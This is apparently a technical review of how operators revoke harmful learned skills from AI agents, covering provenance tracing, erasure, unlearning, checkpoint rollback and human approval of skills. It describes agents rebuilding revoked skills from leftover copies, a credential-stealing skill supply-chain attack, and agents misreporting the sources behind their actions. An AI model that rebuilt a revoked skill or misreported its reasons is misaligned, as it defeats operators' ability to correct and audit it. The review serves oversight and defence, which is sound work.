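Graphiti's ordinary process for taking in text was more selective, keeping only 22 of 358 such decisions as current records. With the filter, the unsafe rates were then 7.5% at the next task and 12.8% two tasks later. The risk depends heavily on what an agent keeps. An agent that repairs deployments and logs "cleared the lock, retried, completed" after every job would leave many examples of the revoked rule.

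Having a second agent review the first one's decision offered little protection when both read from the same store. The first agent chose the unsafe action in 354 runs, and the reviewer chose it too in 341 of them, without having seen the first agent's proposal. Neither agent acted unsafely when the filter covered every agent's reads and the old policy was the only source of the error.

In a test with simulated tools, agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. The retrieval filter cut the number to 8, but a rule that blocked dangerous commands left it at 62. The old policy had permitted actions that the rule did not classify as dangerous.

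### Finding copies and derived items

An operator with good provenance records can start from the revoked skill and follow the links to everything agents derived from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a lesson leaves the lessons based on it unchanged, so the operator has to search every generation. For skills that call other skills, *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) describes a machine-readable inventory that lists each skill with the skills, software packages and outside services it depends on. Such an inventory would show at once which skills run the script clear_and_retry.sh.

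The harder decision is what counts as derived. Ameur and colleagues link each new record to everything in the model's context when it wrote the record. This rule cannot miss an influence that passed through the context, but it also catches records that merely happened to be written alongside the revoked item. If a record drew on f source messages and users withdraw a random share p of all messages, the chance that the record survives is about:

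(1 − p)ᶠ

If each message has a 1% chance of being withdrawn, a record based on 4 messages survives 96% of the time, while one based on 130 survives 27% of the time. Measured results were similar: withdrawing 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived records when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. An operator who wants to lose fewer records to each revocation should therefore have agents write lessons from small amounts of material.

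Another way to limit the loss is to keep a derived item that has other support. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory system that removes a stored relation only when no other conversation supports it, and withholds affected summaries until it has rewritten them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to an agent's plans and claims, but keeps a whole plan even if an unaffected source supports only part of it. That is too lenient for a dangerous step. If a skill for nightly releases draws on both the lock-file skill and the software maker's manual, the release skill should stay only if the manual supports the deletion itself.

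Some records depend on a skill without linking to it. For example, a note that nightly releases need no supervision may depend on agents being able to clear locks safely, yet not mention the skill they use to do so. *TRACE* (2026) applies explicit revocations directly but uses a model to propose and check these implied dependencies, and acknowledges that it may miss some. *MemCut* (2026) tested requests to forget across five memory designs and four models, and found that the main difficulty for its deletion methods was finding all the relevant records. Where provenance is incomplete, the operator should also search for the script's name, its cryptographic fingerprint and the wording of the rule, and have a person sort the results.

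### Removing residual copies

In *OBLIVION* (August 2026), Shan, Qian and colleagues studied how an agent might rebuild a revoked skill from what remains. Broadly, the agent finds leftover material, works out the procedure from it, and saves the result in a reusable form. Each step can look harmless, since agents have good reasons to read old files and write new scripts.

The system removes material in three steps from six kinds of store: the skill registry, searchable memory, files, transcripts, tool descriptions, and a control on the agent's behaviour, which is so far only a placeholder.

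1. A component for each store finds material linked to the revoked skill and prepares to delete it or to replace it with a marker. It can still reverse the change at this point.
2. If the preparation fails in any store, the system undoes the preparations in the others.
3. Otherwise it makes the changes and writes a receipt for each to a log. If a change fails at this stage, the log is still there to show how far the removal got.

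Because the search may miss copies, the system also labels any material derived from a leftover copy and keeps the label when the agent summarises or rewrites that material. The agent may still read and summarise labelled material, but the system checks it before it is saved as a helper program, registered as a tool or run.

Without a defence, all 88 attempts to rebuild a revoked skill succeeded. With an earlier set of rules, 66 succeeded, and with the full system, 10 did. The full system also passed all 64 ordinary tasks in the same benchmark and blocked none of the benchmark's eight harmless tasks that resembled an attack. On a separate set of 30 attacks, 6 still succeeded.

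The cases are simulated with dummy data, and the system only records what would have happened to registries and outside services. The 88 successes show that rebuilding is possible under conditions designed to allow it, but they don't measure how often a working agent would do it.

The fall to 10 successful attacks is also hard to interpret. The system blocked something in 8.1% of cases, the same share as under the earlier rules, and in another 45.6% it logged a warning and let the action continue. If those shares refer to all 160 cases in the benchmark, it blocked something in about 13, while successful attacks fell by 78. Erasure may account for part of the difference, but the main comparison does not test erasure alone. The paper cautions that logged warnings are not evidence of enforcement in real use.

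Stricter removal can disrupt ordinary work. On 128 harmless tasks chosen to look like skill restoration, agents passed 84.4% without a defence and 74.2% with the system. With a version that erased more aggressively, they passed only 18.8%. For the lock-file skill, deleting every file that mentions locks would also disrupt ordinary work, because engineers and agents need most of those files.

### Testing that the skill cannot return

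An agent that no longer mentions the skill may still use it, so the tester has to check what the agent does. For the lock-file skill, the tester can reuse the sandbox test with a live deployment and check whether the deployment's lock survives. *MemCut* warns that an assistant's failure to answer a question does not prove that it has forgotten. Saleh and colleagues found that some replies containing the deleted secret were counted as failures to answer because the scoring program did not read the part of the reply where the secret appeared.

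Their benchmark has a feature worth copying. It compares an agent that saw the secret before its deletion with a matched agent that never saw it:

Δ = rate after deletion − rate without exposure

For secrets, the second rate was zero in their main test. It may be higher for the lock-file skill, since deleting a stale lock file is common advice that a model could have learned in training. Suppose an agent with the old store deletes a live lock in 9 of 20 runs, and an agent whose store never held the skill does so in 2 of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction only about 1.5% of the time, so a residual copy is the likely cause. The two deletions by the agent whose store never held the skill need a different remedy, such as a ban on deleting live locks.

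The tester should repeat the test after restarting the agent and after restoring a backup, because either can bring back old material. The library also needs protection against new versions of the revoked skill. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that blocks a deleted secret from being stored again, but it matches only the exact text, so a reworded skill would pass, and it cannot remove existing copies. Making the live-process case a permanent part of the admission gate is safer, because any future skill that touches locks would then have to handle it.

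### Copies installed elsewhere

An operator can search its own stores, but a shared skill may have spread beyond them. In July 2026, an attacker published look-alike versions of skills for Paperclip, an AI tool, on the public registry skills.sh. The copies were harmless when the registry first listed them, but on July 11 the attacker added instructions to steal passwords and other credentials. By August 2, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installations, though this is not a count of unique users. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the companies behind skills.sh and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of its report.

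That removal did not reach copies that people had already installed. Zenity Labs warned that the instructions might remain on users' machines, in other code repositories and on sites that collect skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that users had to remove them by hand. Removing a malicious skill is not enough if its code has already run, and Zenity Labs advised treating any machine where this had happened as compromised. It also advised users to replace the credentials within the code's reach unless they could rule out that it had run.

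*skills registry threat models* (2026) explains why recalls are difficult. Many registries are only lists of links, so withdrawing a skill just means removing its link. A working recall requires a way to mark a version as bad so that agents' software won't load it, a log of who downloaded it, and a way to notify them. Some registries also free a deleted skill's name after a fixed period, which lets someone else publish under it. Software that checks only the skill's name and version, and not the files' fingerprint, could then load the new publisher's files.

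A company with its own library can make a revocation hold more easily than a public registry can. It can keep one list of revoked fingerprints and have every team's software check it before loading a skill. An edited copy will have a different fingerprint, so the library's operator still has to ask each team whether it adapted the skill.

### Erasing the skill or keeping it as evidence

Deleting a revoked skill's text, trace and test results would destroy the evidence needed to establish why the admission gate let it through and which deployments it affected. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps old versions for auditors but excludes them from normal retrieval. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest keeping suspect records in a separate store that the agent cannot search.

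An archive folder that the repair agent can read is a residual copy. The operator should therefore give auditors their own account for the archive and deny access to every agent. The only exception is an agent that helps with audits, runs in isolation and cannot write to shared memory.

Erasure is the better choice when the item itself is dangerous to keep, for example because it contains a password or personal data. Ameur and colleagues propose doing this by destroying encryption keys. Their system encrypts every record and derives the key of a new record, d, from the keys of the records it came from:

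k(d) = H(k(p₁), …, k(pₘ), F(d))

Here p₁ to pₘ are the sources, H is a function that mixes its inputs irreversibly, and F(d) is a secret value specific to the new record. Once the operator destroys the secret behind one source, nobody can compute the key of anything derived from it. The derived records become unreadable wherever they are, including in old backups, so the operator does not have to find them. In the test where ordinary deletion left 70 of 71 secrets recoverable, giving each record a separate key left 67, and linked keys left none.

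The method does not work on a copy that left the system in readable form, or on information that another source repeats. It would also be a poor fit for the lock-file skill, because that skill contains no secret and investigators still need its trace. The operator should instead keep one archived copy of the skill, delete the rest, and leave a marker in the library with the reason for the revocation. Revoking a skill that has been trained into a model's weights requires different methods.

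### Dependent skills and past actions

Leaving skills built on a revoked one in use is risky, but removing them all may stop useful work. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a system that withdraws every derived item at once, rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, tests the results, and returns an item to use only if everything it needs has also passed. In six memory systems without such a procedure, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items stayed available to the agent. None did with the paper's system, which follows from its design as long as the provenance is complete.

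Since repairs use time and computing power, the system chooses the set of items that maximises:

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the value of repairing item i, cᵢ is the cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. The set can include an item only if it also includes everything that item depends on. Suppose λ is 1, a safe replacement for the lock-file skill has value 1 and cost 4, and the nightly-release skill that needs it has value 8 and cost 3. The replacement alone scores −3, but the two together score 2, so both are worth repairing. In tests, this rule achieved at least 91% of the successful repairs that attempting everything would have, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

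However, the system did not restore most withdrawn items. On a tool-use benchmark, it restored 22.4% of the items it considered for repair after a deletion, and 45.1% when it had a corrected source. An operator who can supply a safe replacement with the revocation will therefore probably lose fewer items.

None of this repairs the damage agents have already done. Wang and colleagues state that their method can correct an agent's memory and its record of a task, but cannot undo irreversible effects in the outside world. Those effects require a compensating action, such as restoring the half-converted database from a backup and re-entering the later changes. The operator should use the logs to find every deployment in which an agent loaded the skill, including those that reported success, because a damaged database can go unnoticed for weeks.

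Their results also suggest testing again after a repair. Their method reruns only the affected steps. On 150 test cases, it produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a model judged what to repair. But with their method, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases when an agent reused the repaired memory, compared with 12.1% for the other method.

### Checklist for the lock-file skill

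| Task | What to do | Complete when |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Mark every version of clear-deploy-lock as revoked and have the loading software refuse it | An attempt to load it by search, name and file path fails each time |
| Restart | Stop agents that have the skill in their context, have a person check any deployment in progress, and start them again without it | No running agent has the skill in its context, plan or cache |
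| Search | Look for the folder, the script's fingerprint, the original trace, summaries, job notes, backups and skills that call the script | A person has reviewed the results, including matches without a provenance link |
| Withdraw | Take the nightly-release skill and other derived items out of use | Each has either passed its tests without the revoked rule or stayed out of use |
| Recall | Notify every team that downloaded or adapted the skill | Each team has confirmed removal, or the record lists it as outstanding |
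| Archive and remove | Move one copy, its trace and its test results to a store that agents cannot read, then delete or mark the other copies | Every store has returned a receipt, and backups have an expiry date or a rule to repeat the removal after a restore |
| Test | Recreate a lock error with a live process, using the cleaned store and a store that never held the skill | The lock survives every run with the cleaned store, including after a restart and a restored backup |
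| Prevent return | Add the live-process case to the admission gate | A reworded copy of the old skill fails the gate |
| Repair | Find every deployment that used the skill and check its database | Someone has repaired each damaged database or recorded why that is impossible |
| Record | Log who revoked the skill, when and why, with the search results, receipts, test results and known gaps | An auditor who was not involved can follow each decision |

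## Skills that have been trained into the model

Every step of revoking a skill depends on finding something, such as a folder, a trace or a backup. If the company also trains its repair agent on records of past deployments, the habit of deleting lock files may end up in the model's weights, where there is no skill file to read or delete. Comparing the weights before and after training shows which numbers changed, but not what the agent learned.

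### Auditing without a file

An auditor can still test behaviour. The most useful test is to run the model from before training and the current model on the same tasks, both with an empty memory and no skill library, so that any difference comes from the weights. However, testers find only what they think to look for. Anyone who read the lock-file skill could see that it never checks for a live process, but someone testing the trained model would have to suspect that fault before they could test for it.

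The auditor also needs a record of each training run that includes the traces used, the skills in the agent's context when it produced them, and the *checkpoints* (saved versions of the model) from before and after the run. If a trace later turns out to show a bad repair, the auditor can use these records to find every checkpoint trained on it.

The operator should log rejected updates too. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, points out that a gate that rejects every update lets no harmful ones through, but the robot makes no progress. It recommends measuring how many useful and how many harmful updates get through.

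### How a skill moves into the weights

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, train an agent to work without its written skills. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. The model starts with every skill file in its context and finishes with none. If there are N files and training has S stages, the largest number of files allowed at stage s is, apart from rounding:

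M(s) = N · (S − s) / (S − 1)

With six files and three stages, the limits are six, three and then zero files. Each file has its own test tasks, and the researchers regularly compare how well the model does on them with and without skills. They drop any file that no longer helps and keep the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit.

A model with 3 billion weights trained with SKILL0 completed 87.9% of tasks in a simulated household, compared with 82.4% for SkillRL, which keeps skills in the context. SKILL0 used about 380 tokens of context per step, while SkillRL used 2,210. This comparison favors SKILL0 because the researchers ran a reduced version of SkillRL at that size. With 7 billion weights, the two methods tied on the household tasks, and SkillRL did better on search questions (47.1% against 44.4%). Much of the reduction in tokens comes from converting the agent's history into a compressed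 image, since a model trained on plain text without any skills used 1,020 tokens per step.

*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares performance with and without a skill, and uses the result to adjust training so that it favours success without the skill. The paper reports improvements of 5.5% and 4.4% over the best earlier internalisation method on two benchmarks.

### References to a skill that is no longer there

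A simpler method is to let an agent work with the skill, keep its successful runs, and train the same model on those runs with the skill removed from the prompt. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, used a language model to audit agents trained this way on household tasks, online shopping and visual puzzles. The agents referred to the missing skill in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, depending on the model and benchmark. One agent that had to find a lamp began its reasoning with "According to the skills", although it had been given none. People agreed with the auditing model on 255 of 260 cases it flagged.

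The agents had learned these phrases from the training runs, where the skill was still present. Telling the agent not to mention the skill during those runs raised the share of runs with such references from 38.9% to 51.9%, and some of them now cited that instruction.

Such references can mislead an investigation. If the repair agent deletes a live lock and cites the deployment guide as its reason, an investigator might spend days looking for a surviving copy of the guide when the rule is in the model's weights.

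Liu and colleagues built a detector that finds these sentences so training can skip them. Skipping them cut the rate by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no statistically significant loss of task success. In agents trained without the detector, later reinforcement learning left the rate at 69% to 86% of its earlier level, because the reward depended on completing the task and not on citing a real source. The detector corrects what the agent says about its reasons but leaves the learned behaviour in place. It also removes a clue to where that behaviour came from, which makes the training records more important.

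### Deciding that the model no longer needs the file

A file that the model has absorbed takes up context for nothing, so an operator will want to retire it. *Beyond Gain* examines how to recognise this point. Let A be the model's score on a task with the skill and U its score without it. Several existing rules look only at the gain, A − U, and retire a skill when the gain is close to zero. There are three main cases:

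| State of the skill | A | U | Gain | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalised | High | High | Near zero | Retire the file for this model |
| Working | High | Low | Large | Keep it |
| Uncovered: the model fails either way | Low | Low | Near zero | Repair it, or keep it for other models |

The gain is the same for an internalised skill and an uncovered one, and repeating the task more often cannot tell them apart. The proposed rule therefore does not use the gain and retires a skill only if U is at least 0.8.

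A high U is still ambiguous, because the task may simply not need the skill. Almost any model could clear a lock if the error message named the file and said that its process had died. The paper therefore adds a *validity gate*, which trusts a high score only if the skill raises some other model's score on the same task by more than 0.1:

max (Aᵥ − Uᵥ) > 0.1, taken over the other models v

The researchers generated tasks from skills in a public collection and ran four models on them. The gate accepted 844 of the 1,165 tasks, but only 52.6% of the tasks on which the main model scored 0.8 or more without the skill. Nearly half of the apparent internalisation therefore came from tasks that the gate rejected because the skill helped none of the other models. Some of those models may already have had the ability, so a rejected task doesn't show whether the main model has internalised the skill,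 and the skill file is kept.

A rule that retired skills whose gain was within 0.1 of zero removed 57.5% of uncovered skills. The new rule removed none, but only because the researchers define an uncovered skill as one with a U below 0.4. In a fairer test, they used one task to decide whether to retire a skill and another to determine its true state. The gain rule wrongly retired 45% of uncovered skills and the new rule 14%, based on just 29 decisions.

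Neither rule is very consistent. When the researchers tested the same skill on a different task, the new rule's verdicts agreed with a score of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the gain rule's agreed with a score of 0.23. Varying the tasks reduces errors more than repeating them. Running three tasks once each misclassified 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times.

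The researchers also deleted the 18 skills that their rule retired on SkillsBench and detected no loss (the average score rose by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5). The rival rules caused no detectable loss either, so this result doesn't show that the new rule is better. Verdicts conflicted among the four models for 37% of skills, so an operator has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

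Retiring the file leaves the ability in place. That is harmless for a useful skill, but if the skill is dangerous, a high U means deleting its file will change little. U also measures success rather than safety, so the model has to pass the live-process test without the file before an operator treats the lock-file skill as revoked.

### Ways back

An operator who finds a harmful habit in the weights has three main options.

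| Option | What it requires | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A saved version from before the harmful training | Everything the model has learned since |
| Detach an adapter, a small add-on set of weights | Training that changed only the adapter | Every lesson stored in that adapter |
| Machine unlearning, which trains the model to lose certain knowledge | Examples of what it should lose | Often some of its other abilities, with no assurance that the habit is gone |

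According to *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026), an operator can delete a memory entry or keep versions of a workflow, but undoing a harmful change to the weights may require restoring an earlier checkpoint or running training again.

Restoring a checkpoint from before the harmful training is the most complete remedy, because it returns the model to exactly what it was. If the company trains its agent every week and finds the fault after ten weeks, restoring the checkpoint also removes the good lessons from those ten weeks. The company can recover them by retraining from the old checkpoint without the lock-file traces, provided it kept the data and knows which traces to leave out. Restoring a checkpoint does not help if the model already had the habit from its original training.

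*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an agent that stores each lesson in its own adapter and never changes the base model or earlier adapters. The base model always tries a task first. If it makes a mistake, the software looks for an adapter from a task with a similar goal and loads it for the retry, or trains a new one. An operator could withdraw one lesson by deleting its adapter.

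An adapter is no easier to read than other weights. Choosing one by similarity can also repeat the original error, since "repair a blocked deployment" describes both a case where the process is dead and one where it is still running. Adapters need not reduce performance much. In tests by Liu and colleagues, training an adapter on runs with the skill removed gave success rates within 4.6 points of those from training all the weights. On one shopping benchmark, though, the agent referred to the missing skill in 79.8% of runs, up from 46.0%.

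In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) build a removable part into the model. They reserve some weights for a chosen subject. Examples labelled with that subject update only those weights, and the model learns from other examples with the reserved weights set to zero. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, but this slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. The method suits subjects that a developer knows in advance are risky, but not bad habits that nobody expected.

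### Whether unlearned abilities return

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge is gone. They used several methods to make models unlearn scientific paper abstracts and program code, then briefly trained the models again on a set no larger than the one removed. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one 6-billion-parameter model before unlearning, after unlearning, and after the further training.

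| Unlearning method | Further training on | Removed material | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training, moderate | The removed material | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Reverse training, aggressive | The removed material | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Changes only to influential weights | Unrelated material | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

Reverse training adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the chosen text. In the first two rows, it also ruined the model's other abilities. Brief training afterward restored everything lost under moderate settings but nothing lost under aggressive ones. In the main experiments, training on a tenth of the removed material was enough to restore performance.

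The last row comes closest to what an operator wants, since the removed material stayed mostly lost after further training. But the model also lost 12 points on other material, and the test was easier to pass because the further training did not include the removed text.

One possible explanation, from *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), is that unlearning adds a single inhibitor that suppresses all the chosen knowledge. Training on any part of that knowledge would then remove the inhibitor and bring back the rest. If this is right, agents that keep learning are especially likely to recover what they unlearned. A repair agent that keeps training on its deployments, many of which involve locks, might recover the old habit without anyone attacking it.

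Preventing a model from learning something works better than removing it later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion weights without most medical texts, then measured how much medical text each needed to match a model trained on everything. The largest needed 100,000 tokens. Unlearning after training raised this to 150,000, while reverse training on medical texts at regular intervals throughout the original training raised it to 2.09 million. Even that is only about 0.01% of the text in the original training, so a determined person could still undo the protection with relatively little text.

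Shilov and colleagues found a gap in the same direction: undoing unlearning took 13 million tokens, while undoing their own method took 92 million. Filtering out the biology articles did about as well, at 85 million. Only the ratios within each study are informative, because filtered models of similar size needed 0.12 million tokens in one study and 85 million in the other. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that unlearning's disadvantage grows with model size.

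All these studies concern knowledge of a subject, and a procedure such as deleting locks may behave differently. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested skills, but broad ones: mathematics, Python programming and understanding particular languages. Its best method recognises requests that call on the skill and blocks them, without retraining. In most tests, it lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. However, a repair agent that lost all its Python would be of little use, and the method leaves the blocked skill in the model.

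An agent can also recover knowledge from its surroundings after its model has unlearned it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found that persistent memory restored access to unlearned knowledge. Tools lowered scores in that study, but in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), agents with tools recovered much of the knowledge, and their scores approached those of the original model. Unlearning the lock-file habit would therefore achieve little if the skill file were still in the library.

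### Whether to keep learned skills outside the weights

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) gives practical reasons not to change a model's weights. An agent that learns by revising its instructions, memory and control code needs no retraining or extra checkpoints, and the approach also works with commercial models whose weights the operator cannot access. The larger advantage for oversight is that people can inspect, test and withdraw skills one at a time.

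One argument against keeping skills as written text is that the agent has to read a skill again at every step where it needs it. In the household tests by Lu and colleagues, the version with skills used about 1,190 more tokens per step than a plain-text version without them, or roughly 36,000 over a 30-step task. Retrieval can also supply the wrong skill.

Performance is the stronger argument for training skills into the model. In the household tests by Liu and colleagues, a small model completed 39.4% of tasks without help, 67.5% with the skill in its context, and 85.0% after 1.25 hours of training on runs with the skill removed. SKILL0 reached 81.0% after 19.1 hours, but the difference is only 11 tasks in 274 and could be due to chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning with no written skill reached 92.0% in 5.65 hours. These figures support training on the task more than internalising skills,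 although doing both gave the best result, 96.4%.

A skill kept in a file can still end up in the weights if the operator trains on the agent's traces. Liu and colleagues trained models with the skill in view, and the models improved by 27 to 37 points on household and shopping tasks even when tested without it. Some of that improvement comes from general practice, but an operator should assume that training on traces teaches the skills behind them.

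Training therefore suits steps that are frequent and stable and where mistakes do little harm. Preferably, these steps are trained into an adapter that the operator can detach. The lock-file skill is rarely needed, dangerous when wrong, and tied to software that changes, so it belongs in a file, and the operator should remove its traces from any training data.

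## Who approves a learned skill, and what law and standards ask

An operator is rarely one person. In the company with the repair agent, one engineer may look after the deployment software, another may run the agent, and a security team may decide what the agent can access. Several teams use the shared library. The company needs to decide who can admit a skill and who is accountable if it ruins a database. A related legal question is whether a system that passed an assessment is still the same system after it learns something new.

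*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from IBM, notes that a memory can come from the agent, its user, another agent or the organisation. It proposes that the memory software enforce a policy on who may create, approve, edit, delete and share each item. In one example, a coding agent learns from a failure that nobody should copy a certain test configuration into live use. If the lesson stays in one developer's agent, colleagues cannot benefit from it or correct it.

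The agent should be able to propose the lock-file skill but not approve it. The engineers who maintain the deployment software can best judge the procedure, because they know what the lock protects. Whoever runs the agent should be able to suspend the skill without asking anyone. Nobody whose performance is measured by the number of completed repairs should approve the skill, because it raises that number.

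### Automatic approval, manual approval and approval by risk

With automatic admission, a skill goes into use as soon as it passes the admission gate and its statistical tests, so the agent can apply it to the next task. But the gate catches only the faults that someone thought to test for, and nobody reviews the skill before the agent uses it.

The opposite policy is for a person to approve every skill. Suppose the company's agents propose 200 skills a week and each review takes 15 minutes, which is enough to read the file, open the trace and check the test results. The reviews would take 50 hours a week, so one reviewer working 40 hours would fall behind by 40 skills a week. After ten weeks, 400 skills would be waiting, and a new one would wait two and a half weeks for review.

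A reviewer in that position will probably speed up. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a literature review labelled as a research draft and not peer reviewed, warns that approval works less well when people have alert fatigue or approve requests by routine. The reviewer's record may not reveal the problem, because if 4 of the 200 skills are harmful, someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The company can test its reviewers by adding a few candidates it knows are faulty, as Giampieri did to test an automatic gate.

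Reviewing a random sample takes less time but lets most faults through. Reviewing 20 of the 200 skills takes five hours. If 4 of the 200 are harmful, the sample has a 65% chance of missing all of them, and on average 3.6 of the 4 go into use unreviewed. Even if 26 were faulty, about one sample in 19 would contain none of them. Sampling can show over several weeks whether the gate is letting many bad skills through, but it is unlikely to stop any particular one.

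Approval by risk reserves people's time for the skills that could do the most damage. The draft review recommends automating low-impact actions and requiring stronger authorisation for irreversible, financial or privacy-sensitive ones. For learned skills, a company could use three criteria and let the most serious one decide:

| Level | Tools used | Data reached | Agents sharing the skill | Approval |
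|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Only reads | Public or routine internal data | One | Automatic after testing |
| Medium | Changes things that are easy to restore | Confidential business data | Several in one team | Automatic for one agent; a person approves sharing |
| High | Deletes, overwrites, sends or pays | Passwords or customer data | Agents in several teams | A person approves before first use |

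The lock-file skill is in the high group both because it deletes a file and because several teams share it. If 30 of the 200 weekly candidates were in that group and the reviewer also sampled 20 of the others, the reviews would take 12.5 hours.

This arrangement depends on sorting the skills correctly. Pandey and colleagues found that skill authors often list the tools a skill uses incompletely, so the company should set the risk level from the code and from what the skill does in a sandbox. It should reassess that level whenever more agents gain access to the skill. Two low-risk skills can also be dangerous in combination, and a reviewer who sees neither skill cannot notice the danger.

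A company can also set conditions on each use of a skill. Google Cloud documents a service that checks an agent's request to load a skill against rules written in ordinary language. One example rule forbids loading any skill that can send messages if the agent has read web pages or incoming email in the same session. The service needs only the conversation history to apply that rule. A similar rule could forbid the lock-file skill during a database conversion, but only if the service could detect that a conversion was in progress.

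### How Zep decides what to admit

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that writes skills from agents' traces. They work for Zep AI, which sells the service.

The service stores an agent's reported outcome separately from the evidence for it. It grades that evidence by who supplied it, and ignores any grade that the sender claims. An agent can only report on itself, which counts as weak evidence. Evidence is strong if it comes from a tool or outside system that the company has registered as a verifier, or from a person with permission to verify outcomes. Only successes with strong evidence can support a new skill.

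The lock-file skill would go through these steps:

1. The deployment software reports that the retry completed. If the company has registered it as a verifier, the evidence is strong. The failed attempt and its retry count as one case, so the agent cannot gain support by trying repeatedly.
2. One model drafts the skill and cites the events in the trace that support each claim. Another model judges each claim against those events, while ordinary program code checks that the cited events exist.
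3. Scanners look for passwords, names and other details of the particular case, and for instructions that came from a tool's output.
4. Because only one case supports the skill, it may not contain identifiers from the trace, and it may apply only to the tools and environments in the evidence. The service admits it as provisional.

The skill could pass all four checks. The trace shows an agent deleting a lock and a deployment completing. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service confirms who reported a result but not that the result is true. Each skill has a field for when not to use it, but that field can be left empty, and one successful run doesn't reveal when deleting the lock would be wrong. Limiting the skill to certain environments would not help if both teams use the same deployment software.

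Chalef and colleagues made automatic approval the default so that a new procedure can help on the next run, and they rely on the checks and on later results to limit the risk. A customer can instead require a person to approve every skill, or only those for certain kinds of task or those that use certain tools. Selecting skills by the tools they use is approval by risk, based on one of the three criteria in the table above.

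Where the service requires approval, only an authenticated person can give it. A program with an API credential, the key that lets software use the service, cannot, which blocks the simplest way for an agent to approve its own work. Sharing a skill also requires a person. Each deployed agent has its own store, and a skill published to another store must satisfy that store's admission policy before agents can find it. In the lock-file story, this would have given someone outside the first team a chance to question the rule.

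The service does not test skills by running them, because that would require a sandbox and access to each customer's systems. A customer can make tests compulsory, run them itself and submit the results. Without such a test, the gate checks whether a skill matches its evidence, but not whether it is safe elsewhere. The company itself would have to require the live-process test.

Once a skill is in use, verified results change its position in search. The score is:

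w = ( k · n/(n + 1) + s ) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate cases that supported the skill, and s is the number of successes in t verified uses. The constant k sets how many uses the starting estimate counts as. With one supporting case, a skill starts at 0.5. If k is 4, ten successes raise the score to 0.86, and one failure then lowers it to 0.80. A use that ruined a database would count as only one failure, so it would hardly affect the skill's rank. If the deployment software were the only verifier, that use would count as a success and the score would go up.

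### When someone deletes the evidence

If a person deletes a trace or an event, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable. The service then schedules a repair of those skills and removes the deleted content. This links a skill to its evidence more strongly than most memory systems do. It would help with revocation, since deleting the first lock-file trace would also disable the skill.

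However, a skill learned partly from the trace would stay in use if it didn't cite it. And if a company deleted old traces to protect its customers' privacy, the rule would disable every skill that cites them, including sound ones, until the company repaired those skills.

An operator should test whether the withdrawal works. In the study of revoked policies, Zep's memory store hid its own marks. That was a different product, but Chalef and colleagues report no test of deletion in the new one.

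The experiments measured whether skills help. A strong model attempted each task, the service wrote skills from its successes, and three weaker models then attempted the same tasks. Skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. Admission was automatic throughout, so the results cannot show whether human approval would have kept out bad skills or delayed good ones.

A reviewer might catch some faults in learned skills. In one case, two versions of a task had conflicting rules, since one asked for items that were "liked and downloaded" and the other for items that were "liked or downloaded". The service kept only one rule, and two of the model set-ups did worse on that group of tasks with skills than without them. A person who compared the skill with both tasks could have noticed the missing rule. But on a benchmark of office work, the service produced 275 skills,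 which would take almost 69 hours to review at 15 minutes each.

### SkillWiki and review by agents

*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that treats skills like pages in a shared encyclopedia. The system writes skills from traces, documents, program scripts and older skills, and keeps links to these sources. Every change begins as a proposal. The system then saves a snapshot, lists the differences, reviews them and releases a new version.

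In SkillWiki, agents by default propose repairs, compare versions, review the changes and publish them. People can inspect the records and intervene at any stage, and their decisions take precedence. Zep also admits skills without a person by default, but it requires one for some decisions, such as sharing, whereas SkillWiki can run from proposal to release with nobody involved.

A right to intervene is useful only if someone notices a reason to use it. The lock-file skill would be one of many, with a plausible source and a tidy list of changes. Having another agent review it would add little if both agents relied on the same records, as the study of revoked policies showed.

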